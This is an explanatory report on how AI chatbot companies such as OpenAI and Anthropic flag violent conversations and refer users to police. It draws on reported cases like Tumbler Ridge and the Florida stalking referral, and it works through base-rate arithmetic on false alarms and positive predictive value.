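# Base rates and false alarms when AI systems flag users as threats

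## How AI companies flag users and when they call the police

Companies that run AI chatbots scan users' conversations for signs that someone may be planning violence. When the software flags a conversation, the company usually handles it internally, often by closing the account. In a small share of cases, the company contacts the police without being asked. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, did so more than 200 times between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026).

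Deciding which users to flag and report to the police is hard because attacks are rare and violent talk is common. People ask chatbots about massacres in the news, write murder scenes, and type things about a former husband that they would never say to him. A company that reports readily will send police to the homes of people who were never going to hurt anyone, while one that is reluctant to report will sometimes withhold messages from a user who goes on to commit an attack.

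A *flag* is a mark that a company, usually through software, puts on a conversation or account that may be dangerous. A *referral* is a report about a user that the company makes to the police or another authority on its own initiative, rather than in response to a warrant. A *threshold* is the level of evidence or probability at which the company takes a given step. Each step can have its own threshold, and the one for a flag is presumably far lower than the one for a referral.

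### From a message to a referral

Suppose a ChatGPT user writes that a former manager deserves to be shot, then asks when the office car park empties. OpenAI's post *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026) gives the fullest public account of what could happen next.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse to give instructions or planning help that could enable violence. Separately, automated systems analyse what users write and how they behave. OpenAI says these systems include classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), reasoning models (language models that work through a problem before answering), blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known material. Hash-matching can't recognise a sentence that nobody has typed before, so the classifiers and reasoning models have to assess the car-park question. They also have to look beyond that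 message, because it is innocent on its own.

The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence*, a reprinted New York Times article from early 2026, describes AutoInvestigator, a channel on OpenAI's internal messaging platform that alerts staff when a user's conversations seem to be becoming more frightening. OpenAI built it after a soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel on New Year's Day 2025. He had asked ChatGPT about explosives five days earlier. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users when the article appeared.

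Trained reviewers read the flagged conversation in context and look for patterns over time because, as OpenAI concedes, software may detect a worrying signal but miss intent or nuance. A reviewer can dismiss the flag if the user spent the previous hour drafting a screenplay about a fired accountant. If the user has instead been naming a real manager for three weeks, the reviewer can close the account, escalate the case for closer review, or both. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content among millions of messages. If that is right, keeping a written promise of review in context depends on having enough reviewers.

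Cases with signs of serious real-world harm go to a deeper investigation, in which staff rate the overall risk against "structured criteria" that OpenAI does not list in the post. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases, which brings this stage closer to *threat assessment*, the professional practice of judging whether a person is moving towards violence and managing the risk. Sean Zadig, Yahoo's chief information security officer, told the New York Times that such work at his company involves finding out where the user lives, what they have posted before and on other platforms, and whether they appear to have the means to follow through. Hardly any of that information is in the chat itself. Threat assessors also look for *leakage*, which is when an attacker tells someone else before the attack that they intend to do harm. When a user tells only a chatbot, no friend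 or colleague hears the remark, so it goes unnoticed unless the company's systems detect it.

OpenAI can end the process by dismissing the case, banning the user or notifying the police. A ban may extend to the user's other accounts, and OpenAI tries to detect new ones. The user can appeal. But a ban does nothing about the former manager, and if it works, OpenAI can no longer follow what the user is thinking. Even so, banning was for a long time the usual response to violent users. Tim Marple, who once worked on OpenAI's investigations team, told the New York Times that while he was there, the team's reports to law enforcement mainly concerned child-exploitation material, which federal law requires companies to report.

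OpenAI has since added milder steps. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reports that under changes announced on 30 October 2026, ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when someone seems to be fixating on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after it has ended several chats this way. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts if it deactivates their teenager's account over violence.

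### The written criteria and how they changed

Outsiders cannot see the threshold for a referral directly. They can read OpenAI's published wording, which has shifted.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) said that if human reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", the company "may refer it to law enforcement". In the April 2026 post, the company says it notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The later wording changes "threat" to "risk", drops "serious physical", adds "credible" and removes "may". Some of this could be loose drafting, since both texts are blog posts and neither is the protocol that reviewers work from.

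OpenAI now describes its criteria as flexible, to allow for a user who never discusses the target, means and timing of an attack but may still pose an imminent risk. This implies that reviewers previously wanted to see something like a plan.

That change predates the April post. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, used almost the same words in a letter to Canada's artificial intelligence minister, Evan Solomon, on 26 February. She said the company had worked with outside experts on the criteria "several months ago". According to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*, the company did not answer when reporters asked for the exact date.

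The letter also contains the best available measure of how far the threshold moved. In June 2025 OpenAI banned an account whose owner committed the Tumbler Ridge school shooting in British Columbia the following February. Reviewers considered a referral but decided against it because they saw no "credible and imminent planning". O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer that account under the newer protocol. Hindsight may have influenced this judgement, since the company was reassessing the account after eight deaths. Still, if the statement is accurate, the same evidence would now lead to a referral.

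The move from planning to risk matters for false alarms because reviewers can point to evidence of planning, such as a date or a question about ammunition, but have to predict whether a person is a risk. Companies that no longer require a target, a method and a time should catch some attackers who keep those details to themselves, but they also stop requiring the details that best distinguish an attacker from someone who is only furious.

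Solomon said that OpenAI would review earlier flagged cases and report any that met the new standard to the RCMP, Canada's federal police. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that a company spokesperson did not specifically confirm this. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, sees a gap in the law because proposals to restrict access to chatbots do not specify what a company must do once its systems detect alarming behaviour.

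OpenAI told the New York Times that it doesn't report more freely because it worries about reporting incidents that might turn out to be nothing, given how distressing an interrogation can be. Marple, a former employee, suspects that the company also wants to avoid handing over evidence of how its own product responded to a would-be attacker, which a referral would oblige it to do. That conflict of interest would exist whether or not anyone at OpenAI acted on it.

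### Why self-harm follows a different route

OpenAI's criteria for referring users to the police cover only harm "to others". In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it was not then referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, to respect people's privacy "given the uniquely ...". ChatGPT directs suicidal users to a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in Britain. In rare cases of acute distress, OpenAI may notify a teenager's parents. In April 2026 it announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact.

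Privacy alone cannot explain the difference, because a conversation about killing a manager is just as private as one about suicide. But the manager has agreed to nothing and cannot take precautions against a danger he has not heard of. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* collected reactions to the August 2025 post, and many readers argued that armed officers with little training in de-escalation often make a mental health crisis worse. Reporting could also have a *chilling effect*, in which people hold back lawful speech or requests for help because they fear that someone is watching or will report them. For example, a suicidal person who expects a police visit may stop typing.

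The line between self-harm and threats to others is less clear in practice. The Las Vegas driver shot himself as his vehicle exploded, and seven bystanders were injured. A case like his belongs on both routes, but a reviewer who sees only the despair will treat it as self-harm alone.

### What Anthropic and Google publish

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has a Safeguards Team that monitors use of its products. When it suspects a violation, Anthropic may warn the user or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate access. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts from July to December 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That figure covers violations of every kind, including breaches of the policy on supported regions, so it can't be used to calculate a rate of violent threats. For January to June 2026, Anthropic lists 12,614 reports on child exploitation from hash-matching,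 2,018 from a classifier that looks for previously unknown material, and 193 others, including reports of grooming, trafficking and imminent risk to a minor.

Anthropic's published wording about the police deals mostly with requests from governments. Anthropic hands over user data only on valid legal process, such as a subpoena or warrant, unless it believes that an emergency may result in "imminent physical harm or death" and that quick disclosure may avert it. Another passage describes this exception as covering "danger of death or serious physical injury", without the word "imminent". Both passages apply when the authorities ask first.

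According to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Anthropic Consumer Privacy Policy Takes Effect July 8* (2026), the updated policy permits Anthropic to share users' conversations with law enforcement proactively, on an internal "good faith belief" and without a court order. The clause applies to individual subscribers and free users, but not to business or developer accounts. The article is a secondhand summary of the policy, and the permission alone does not show how often Anthropic shares conversations or on what evidence.

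The two companies also differ on when to end chats. Anthropic let some Claude models end abusive conversations, but made an exception for users who "might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others", according to eWeek's *Anthropic Gives Claude Power to End Harmful Conversations*. Under a change OpenAI made in October 2026, ChatGPT closes chats when the user seems fixated on seriously harming someone. Anthropic presumably hopes that continuing the conversation can still do some good, while OpenAI's rule removes a possible source of encouragement to do harm. Neither company has published evidence on which approach prevents more harm.

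The evidence for Google is more limited. ConductAtlas, a site that compares companies' terms, quotes a YouTube Kids policy under which Google shares individual users' information outside the company on a "good-faith belief". Because that policy covers a children's video service, it doesn't show how Google handles threats typed into its chatbot, Gemini.

### What US law permits

The phrase "good faith" recurs because of American privacy law. The Stored Communications Act, passed by Congress in 1986, generally forbids technology companies to reveal the contents of users' communications without a judge's approval. One exception allows, but does not require, a provider to disclose them in an emergency that threatens death or serious physical injury. In its policy on government requests, OpenAI (2026) describes its test as a good faith belief that such an emergency exists and that the data is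 necessary to prevent the harm. An honest belief can be mistaken, so a false alarm does not by itself put a company outside the exception. OpenAI requires police who request emergency data to describe the emergency and explain why there is no time for legal process, but its own staff must answer those questions when it volunteers the data. Some people want to require companies to make these emergency disclosures. Zadig objects that courts might then treat the companies as agents of the government, which could turn their routine investigations into unreasonable searches under the Constitution.

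### Errors, and three kinds of false alarm

A *false alarm* is a flag or referral of someone who would not have carried out an attack. A *miss* is an attacker whom the company did not flag, or flagged but did not refer. The number of each depends partly on the *base rate*, the share of a group who will carry out an attack in a stated period.

A system's *sensitivity* is the share of real attackers it flags, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless people it flags. If a system flags eight of every ten attackers and one of every hundred harmless users, its sensitivity is 80 per cent and its false-positive rate is 1 per cent. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely the system is to flag a real attacker than a harmless person. Here it is 80. To judge a referral, a police officer needs the *positive predictive value*,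 or PPV, which is the share of flagged people who are real cases. It depends on the base rate as well as on the system. When real cases are rare, nearly all flagged users can be harmless even if the false-positive rate is only 1 per cent.

False alarms also differ in kind, and the remedies differ with them.

Some false alarms come from fiction or research that a reader mistakes for intent. Marple mentioned novelists, people engaged in fantasy, and researchers who invent credible-sounding threats to see how chatbots respond. Defence lawyers, who write about crimes in their work, could set off the same alerts. Reading the whole conversation usually helps, because a reviewer may well find a plot outline there. It helps less against deliberate deception. Al-Sibai raises the possibility of "swatting", in which someone poses as an enemy and types threats to send armed police to that person's home.

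Other false alarms come from users who are angry but don't intend to act. The user names the manager and wants him to suffer, but isn't thinking of doing anything about it. The reviewer has read the words correctly, and reading more of the transcript may not reveal the user's intent. Zadig said that even if the user turns out not to have been serious, "we're not in the position to determine what's happening behind the keyboard", and that a company that learns of a threat therefore has an ethical obligation to act.

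In the hardest cases, the user intends to carry out an attack at the time of the conversation but would never have gone through with it. He might change his mind after a night's sleep or a call from his sister, or he might never get hold of a gun. These cases are false alarms by the definition above, even though no reviewer misread the conversation and many people would want someone to check on the user. They are also nearly impossible to count. If officers visit and no attack follows, the visit may have prevented one, or the user may never have attacked anyone anyway. An arrest does not show which is true, since police can arrest a person for making a threat that he would not have carried out.

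Marple wants companies to report more, and wants lawmakers to require suspicious-activity reports like those banks file, so that police officers rather than company employees decide which threats are credible. OpenAI's published policy is to contact the police only about imminent and credible risks. Mike German, a former FBI agent, warns that more reports might overwhelm officers, who can do little with any that are not "timely, relevant and actionable". Others would send most flagged users to clinicians, crisis lines or relatives, because they expect a police visit to do more harm than good to a person in crisis.

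## Reported cases of missed attackers and disputed alarms

About ten cases made public since January 2025 show how companies' thresholds work in practice. In some, a chatbot user carried out an attack and the company had told nobody beforehand. In others, the company called the police about a user who had attacked no one. Nearly all the detail comes from journalists, court papers and police reports, because the companies have published hardly any of the conversations.

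### Attackers whom OpenAI did not report

A soldier blew up a Cybertruck in Las Vegas on 1 January 2025. Five days earlier, according to The Star, he had asked ChatGPT how much Tannerite, a dynamite-like material, he could legally buy and what calibre of gun would set it off. He also asked where to get supplies between Colorado and Nevada, and which phones need no personal information to activate. An OpenAI investigator looked for his account only after the police had identified him, days after the explosion. The company then gave the logs to the Las Vegas police.

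None of these questions mentions hurting anyone. A target shooter might ask about the Tannerite and the gun, and many people want an anonymous phone. A reviewer who saw all the questions together might have worried, but would have had no threat to cite in a referral.

OpenAI also contacted the police only after the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which a gunman killed two people and injured five. The accused man had more than 270 conversations with ChatGPT in the year before the shooting (Lopez, *Young Man in Palm Beach Sentenced for Using ChatGPT*, 2026). A company spokesperson denied that ChatGPT was responsible for the crime (Michigan Public, *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*, 2026).

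The Tumbler Ridge case is different because OpenAI's software did flag the user. Over several days in June 2025, a young woman in British Columbia described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that about a dozen employees discussed the messages. Some thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged senior managers to call the Canadian police. The managers declined because they saw no credible and imminent risk, and OpenAI banned the account.

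On 10 February 2026 the user, then 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She drove to the local secondary school, where she killed an education assistant and five pupils aged 12 and 13, and then killed herself. The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) reported 27 injured. The public learned of the earlier ban about ten days later, through reports such as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

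She had also opened a second account, which OpenAI did not discover until the police released her name. The Next Web's judgement that "the detection worked" is true of June 2025, but OpenAI then failed to notice that someone it had banned over violent messages was using ChatGPT again. The ban therefore gave less protection than it seemed to.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in a letter dated 23 April 2026, saying he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". The letter did not mention the employees who had wanted to alert them. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). Eby had earlier said that OpenAI had the opportunity to prevent the shooting.

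It may have had that opportunity, but nobody can show that a referral would have worked. The Next Web points out that the police might not have acted on it, and that Canadian law might not have let them do much based on ChatGPT conversations. Officers who visited in June might have found something alarming in the house, or just a teenager who said she was writing stories. Any effect of one visit might also have worn off over the next eight months.

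The managers may have applied their threshold correctly, since an attack that came eight months later was arguably not imminent in June 2025. In that case, the fault for missing the attacker lay mostly in the threshold, which OpenAI has since loosened. But some of the employees reportedly did see an imminent risk, and outsiders cannot tell which reading was more reasonable because the messages remain unpublished.

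### The former girlfriend in Florida

The best-documented referral concerns a 25-year-old financial analyst in Palm Beach County, Florida. He began writing to ChatGPT in March 2026, a few weeks after his girlfriend of six months left him. According to Lopez, the analyst soon went from discussing the breakup to threatening to kill her by the end of the month. He described waiting with flowers in the car park of her gym and, if she turned him down, shooting her and then himself.

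OpenAI's systems flagged the conversations, staff reviewed them, and the company sent an emergency disclosure to the FBI. The FBI passed two months of messages to the county sheriff's office about six days before the man's arrest in May, according to Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese account of the case. These reports do not include the date of OpenAI's first flag, so the wait between the first violent message and the referral could have been up to about two months.

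The deputy who read the logs had only the man's messages, not ChatGPT's replies. According to the Palm Beach Post, as quoted by the Daily Wire, the deputy thought the messages showed rehearsal and planning rather than "vague emotional outbursts." On its own this would be weak evidence, because the deputy couldn't see what the man was responding to.

But the police had other evidence. ifeng's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), drawing on USA Today, reports that officers went to check that the woman was safe. She had screenshots of harassing messages from a series of anonymous numbers, which had kept coming however often she blocked them. The sender had included pictures of a rifle, a pistol, a shotgun, zip ties and latex gloves. On her 21st birthday, one message contained only the name of the place where she was at that moment. According to Colton's *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads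 Guilty in Stalking Case* (2026), detectives matched the messages to the chats through details particular to the man.

The woman was frightened but had not gone to the police. She hoped he would stop, and she still had feelings for him. So the referral exposed a crime already under way that the police had no other obvious way to discover. That is a strong argument for making the referral, and it doesn't depend on predicting a murder.

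On 13 August the man pleaded guilty to making written threats to kill or injure, aggravated stalking and unlawful use of a communication device. The judge withheld adjudication, which spared him a formal felony conviction, and imposed eight years of probation, the first two with an ankle monitor. The woman approved the deal.

The plea establishes that he threatened and stalked her, but not whether he would have killed her. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, says his lawyer stated that he owned no guns. If that is true, his boasts of buying weapons were lies meant to terrify her, and his plan was less ready than it looked. The report also dates his threat to kill her "by the end of this month" to March, which would mean the deadline had passed at least a month before his arrest. Neither point shows that she was safe, because he could still have bought a gun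 or chosen a later date.

### The farmer in Brazil

No comparable evidence from outside the chat has emerged in the other OpenAI referral with a detailed public account. Brazilian authorities accused a 36-year-old farmer in the state of Espírito Santo of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. Rijo reports that the referral went from OpenAI to the FBI and then to Brazil's Ministry of Justice.

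The authorities released the farmer on 13 August 2026 after holding him for 54 days. He had to wear an electronic bracelet and stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's answers.

The lawyer's objection has some merit. If a user writes "then I would do it at night", the sentence could be part of a confession, a reply to a leading question or a story that the chatbot is helping to write. In Florida, detectives had the same kind of one-sided record, but the texts on the woman's phone resolved most of the doubt. A full transcript might resolve some of the doubt in the farmer's case. It would also show how ChatGPT answered a man who, according to prosecutors, was planning to kill a child.

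Some coverage already presents the allegation as fact. Lopez describes the farmer as "planning to kill" his son and calls the arrest timely. In October, OpenAI wrote that its referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to a news report on the case. This referral may have disrupted a plot, but the case can't support that claim while the farmer denies guilt and the outside evidence remains unpublished.

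### Anthropic's referrals

Anthropic's known referrals mostly concern threats against Anthropic itself. The company reported threats against its executives and employees to the San Francisco police at least nine times in 2026. Five of these threats came through Claude or its customer support chat, according to Focal News' *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026), which relays the San Francisco Standard's review of police records. In all five cases, Anthropic gave the police identifying details such as names, email addresses and phone numbers, even when its security staff doubted the threat was credible.

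In June a customer in Oklahoma who had spent more than $1,000 on credits to build an app could not get a refund or reach a human agent. He wrote in Anthropic's support chat that he would come to the office with his pistol. An Anthropic security employee ran a background check, found a criminal history involving violence, and told the police he believed the threat, although Anthropic has no office in Oklahoma. The customer later said that Anthropic "did what it was supposed to do" by reporting him, and that he still uses Claude.

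On 29 July another user announced, largely in capital letters, a plan to take 20 pounds of plastic explosive to the San Francisco headquarters that afternoon. The user denied being in crisis. Claude replied with a suicide helpline and the emergency number. Anthropic filed its police report the next day. The analyst who spoke to the police thought the threat was not credible because no attack had happened, a sensible conclusion on 30 July but one nobody could have drawn when the message arrived. He added that the offices were closed for the week.

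In August a man told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) gives the timing, based on the San Francisco Standard's reporting. The man wrote on a Friday afternoon, and Anthropic notified the police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned his account. He told the newspaper he had been joking. By 4 September the police had not arrested or charged him.

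A gap of more than three days is hard to reconcile with an emergency. The Anthropic employee who spoke to the police said he was not worried for his own safety and wanted the incident on record. A company can reasonably want this, especially when its executives face real threats. Brinsa notes that, days after the August messages, guards stopped a man in Anthropic's lobby who said an executive would be killed. But creating a record for later use is a different purpose from preventing imminent harm, and it requires much weaker evidence.

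According to The American Prospect, Anthropic told police that the man intended to kill its employees but refused to show them the August messages, citing internal policy. In the July case, the police report quotes the user's words. Tone is most of what separates a threat from a bad joke, and officers can't judge it from a name and a summary.

In the September case, the threat was against a sheriff's office rather than Anthropic. According to Brinsa, a 30-year-old woman from Bonita Springs, Florida, told Claude shortly after 5 a.m. on a Saturday that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. About twenty hours later, she added that she had gotten a new gun. According to the arrest report, as described in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic's monitoring detected the statements and a human review team then reported them. Deputies arrested her at home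 without incident.

On 30 September, four days after the first message, prosecutors filed a felony charge under a Florida statute on written threats of mass shootings or terrorism. The court set her arraignment for 2 November. The sheriff said she had told investigators that she used AI like a "diary". Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, infers that she did not know Anthropic's employees could read her chats. If so, she was not trying to frighten anyone. That might matter a good deal to whether she is guilty, but less to whether she was dangerous, because people do write real plans in diaries.

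In the most recent case, a South Korean man in his forties grew frustrated with Claude's answers on 24 November and threatened to blow up Anthropic's headquarters. Moon (2026), in *Korean police visit man's home after bomb threats made on Claude*, reports that Anthropic alerted the FBI immediately and that the FBI asked South Korea's police for help. Officers traced his internet address and searched his flat in Namyangju for explosives on 2 December, with a tactical unit on standby, but found nothing. He said he had been swearing at the chatbot as a joke, and the police ended the investigation immediately.

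Moon adds that the police were still considering whether a threat typed to a chatbot, rather than posted in public, could be a crime. A day later, New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) reported that they had closed the case. The police searched the man's home eight days after the message, which would probably have been too late if he had been both serious and close to California.

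### Which cases are settled

Whether an alarm counts as false depends on what the user would have done without police intervention. Outside evidence can rarely establish that, though it can often establish what the user wrote or did.

| Case | Main evidence outside the chat | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| **Confirmed** | | |
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | The explosion | Whether a reviewer would have recognised the danger |
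| Tumbler Ridge, February 2026 | The killings | Whether a referral would have prevented them |
| Florida former girlfriend, May 2026 | Texts she had kept; guilty plea | Whether he would have attacked her |
| **Disputed** | | |
| Brazilian farmer, June 2026 | None reported | Whether he had any plan |
| San Francisco rifle threat, August 2026 | None reported | Whether he was joking |
| Florida diary case, September 2026 | None reported | Whether she meant it, and whether it was a crime |
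| **Unknowable, or nearly so** | | |
| Oklahoma refund threat, June 2026 | His admission; a history of violence | Whether he would have travelled |
| San Francisco bomb threat, July 2026 | No attack followed | Whether the user ever intended one |
| South Korean bomb threat, November 2026 | A search that found nothing | Very little |

The Florida State University shooting is missing from the table because the published accounts say too little about what OpenAI's systems detected beforehand.

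The South Korean case comes closest to a proven false alarm. The man had no explosives, lived an ocean away from the building he threatened, and gave an explanation that the police believed. This doesn't fully prove that the alarm was false, since the lack of explosives in his flat shows only that he had not started preparing an attack. But under a standard that strict, every angry customer would count as a possible bomber.

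A conviction in the Florida diary case would prove only that the woman made a threat. A company that counted convictions as correct referrals would therefore overstate how many attacks it had prevented.

### Which cases reach the public

These cases are a biased sample of what companies see. When someone commits a mass killing, reporters and investigators search the killer's accounts, and any earlier flag becomes a scandal. A police visit that ends with officers accepting an explanation usually goes unreported. The person visited has good reason to keep quiet and may never learn which company reported them. The South Korean visit became international news partly because the man had threatened one of the best-known companies in the world.

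The two OpenAI referrals described above date from May and June, so neither is among the more than 200 that the company made between July and September 2026. At Anthropic, Brinsa could discuss two referrals in an article dated 1 December, whereas the San Francisco police records show five arising from chats in that city alone. Those records are also skewed, because a local police force hears about threats to a local company. They reveal little about how Anthropic treats threats to a user's wife or classmates.

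Successful referrals may go unreported too, since someone who gave up a plan after a police visit would be unlikely to announce it. News coverage therefore overrepresents misses that end in deaths and referrals that end in arrests, compared with less dramatic outcomes, good or bad. One of the seven referrals described here has led to a guilty plea, but that proportion is not a reliable estimate of how many referrals are sound.

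Hindsight also distorts how these cases look. Once readers know that a user killed eight people, her earlier messages and everything else she did look like steps towards the killings. The Decoder mentions that she had allegedly simulated a mass shooting in a shopping mall on the gaming platform Roblox. This now seems an obvious warning, but before the attack it would have been one of a great many violent games, most of them played by teenagers who never hurt anyone. The Las Vegas driver's question about anonymous phones also looks more suspicious in hindsight.

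The debate among OpenAI's staff is better evidence than most because it took place before anyone knew the outcome, so hindsight can't explain why some employees were alarmed in June 2025. Hindsight may still have affected how people described the debate, since the public heard about it only after the shooting, when those who had urged a referral had good reason to remember being sure.

It also matters how often the same employees had been alarmed about other people. If they had urged managers to report five accounts that year and one user became a killer, their judgement was extraordinarily good, but if they had urged 5,000 reports, the managers had a much harder choice than the story of one account suggests. OpenAI could review the other accounts its reviewers debated in the same months and count how many of those users later attacked anyone. To test the reviewers' judgement fairly, it could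 mix the Tumbler Ridge messages with messages from those accounts, remove the names, and ask people who do not know the outcomes which users they would report.

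## The arithmetic of predicting rare attacks

A warning sign can appear in nearly every attacker's messages and still be a poor guide to who will attack, so it matters whether OpenAI's alarmed employees had urged five reports that year or 5,000. Psychologists have had the mathematics for this since 1955, when Meehl and Rosen brought base rates into psychological prediction in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*. They argued that a test is worth using only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rate alone would. They also complained that published work on such tests "virtually never" reported base rates, so readers could not tell whether a test met this standard.

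They had noticed colleagues treating a sign's sensitivity as if it were its predictive accuracy, a mistake that *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* (1993) revisited. Someone who makes this mistake hears that 90 per cent of attackers wrote about guns and concludes that a person who writes about guns is 90 per cent likely to attack.

Livermore, Malmquist and Meehl (1968) applied the point to killers in *On the Justifications for Civil Commitment*, where they argued against locking up mentally ill people as dangerous. They supposed that one person in 1,000 will kill, and that a test correctly classifies 95 per cent of killers and 95 per cent of everyone else. Among 100,000 people, the test picks out 95 of the 100 future killers, but also 4,995 of the 99,900 people who will never kill. Fewer than 2 per cent of the people it picks out are future killers.

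### From the base rate to the PPV

Let *b* be the base rate, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-positive rate. Attackers whom the system flags make up *b* × *s* of the population. Harmless people whom it flags make up (1 − *b*) × *f*. The PPV is therefore:

PPV = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

This is Bayes' rule, which converts the probability of a flag given an attacker into the probability of an attacker given a flag.

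The rule is easier to use with odds. Dividing the flagged attackers by the flagged harmless people gives *bs* / ((1 − *b*)*f*), which splits into two parts, *b*/(1 − *b*) and *s*/*f*. The part with *b* is the odds that a person is an attacker before anyone has looked at the evidence, and *s*/*f* is the likelihood ratio. So:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

In the 1968 example, the prior odds are 1 to 999 and the likelihood ratio is 95/5, or 19. The posterior odds are 19 to 999, or about 1 to 53. The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds, which here gives 1.9 per cent.

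### An invented example with a billion users

Every number in this example is invented. A chatbot has 1 billion users, and 200 of them will attack someone in the coming year. The company's software flags 90 per cent of the attackers, or 180 people. It also wrongly flags one in every 10,000 other users, or about 100,000 people. The likelihood ratio is 9,000, yet only 0.18 per cent of flagged users are attackers (the PPV), because the prior odds were about 1 to 5 million.

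The software makes about 100,020 mistakes a year, while declaring every user harmless would result in only 200. Few people would switch the software off for that reason, because failing to notice a massacre is far worse than having an employee read a stranger's short story. A low PPV is therefore tolerable at a stage where little happens to the person flagged.

Reviewers then read the flagged conversations. They refer 80 per cent of the attackers and 1 per cent of the harmless users, or 144 attackers and about 1,000 others. The PPV is now about 12.6 per cent, so roughly one referral in eight concerns an attacker.

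In the example, the company has missed 56 attackers, 20 because the software never flagged them and 36 because a reviewer dismissed the flag. After each of those 36 attacks, journalists could report that the company had known about the killer. The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, has described the same problem in government surveillance, where a system that flags huge numbers of people will probably hold something on anyone who later turns violent, and people then ask why nobody acted. The company's reviewers dismissed those 36 people along with about 99,000 others who never attacked anyone.

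The example can't be used to judge any company's real accuracy, because it uses no company's data and the result depends heavily on the inputs. If the software wrongly flagged one user in a million instead of one in 10,000, with everything else unchanged, the PPV after review would be about 94 per cent.

### When reviewers repeat the software's mistakes

The most doubtful of the invented figures is the 1 per cent of harmless flagged users whom reviewers refer. A reviewer could probably dismiss 99 of every 100 ordinary conversations, but ordinary conversations never reach the reviewer. The software passes on the harmless conversations that look dangerous, and the reviewer then reads the same words that misled the software. If the reviewers still refer 80 per cent of the attackers, the results vary like this:

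| Harmless flagged users whom reviewers refer | Likelihood ratio of the review | Harmless people referred | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 1,000 | 12.6% |
| 10% | 8 | 10,000 | 1.4% |
| 50% | 1.6 | 50,000 | 0.29% |
| 80% | 1 | 80,000 | 0.18% |

In the bottom row, the review achieves nothing except to lose 36 attackers.

This can happen even when reviewers are careful. Suppose that 5 per cent of the harmless flagged users write messages that nobody could distinguish from an attacker's, perhaps because they are furious with a real person and say so in detail. Reviewers refer 80 per cent of those 5,000 people, the same rate as for attackers, but only 1 per cent of the other 95,000, whose messages, such as screenplays, are easier to recognise as harmless. They therefore refer 4,950 harmless people, and the PPV is 2.8 per cent.

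A second check helps most when it draws on something other than the text, such as the messages on the former girlfriend's phone in the Florida case.

Scanning the same users repeatedly raises a related problem. In 2003 the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, warned the US Senate about a proposed anti-terrorism system that would search Americans' records. It calculated that even with 99.9 per cent accuracy, monthly checks on everyone in the country could wrongly identify as many as 3 million citizens a year. Jensen, Rattigan and Blau (2003), in *Information Awareness*, objected that this treats each month's errors as new ones, though the same people would tend to set off the system every time, and so might exaggerate the total as much as tenfold. A chatbot company would therefore flag fewer harmless users than simple multiplication suggests, but it would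 flag some of them, such as crime novelists, repeatedly.

### The Likelihood Ratio Wall

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) rearranges the formula to calculate how good a tool must be to reach a chosen PPV. The paper covers the risk tools that American courts use when deciding whom to hold before trial, and it does not examine chatbots. Those tools are meant to predict arrest for a violent felony during release, which happens to between 2 and 5 per cent of defendants in most places.

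For a target PPV of *a*, the likelihood ratio must be at least:

*a*/(1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*)/*b*

The table runs from the rarest outcome to the most common. The top row shows the result of applying the formula to the invented chatbot, and the other rows show Pollanen's results.

| Base rate | Needed for 25% PPV | For 50% | For 75% | For 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 million | 1.7 million | 5 million | 15 million | 45 million |
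| 1% | 33 | 99 | 297 | 891 |
| 2% | 16.3 | 49 | 147 | 441 |
| 3% | 10.8 | 32.3 | 97 | 291 |
| 5% | 6.3 | 19 | 57 | 171 |
| 10% | 3.0 | 9.0 | 27 | 81 |

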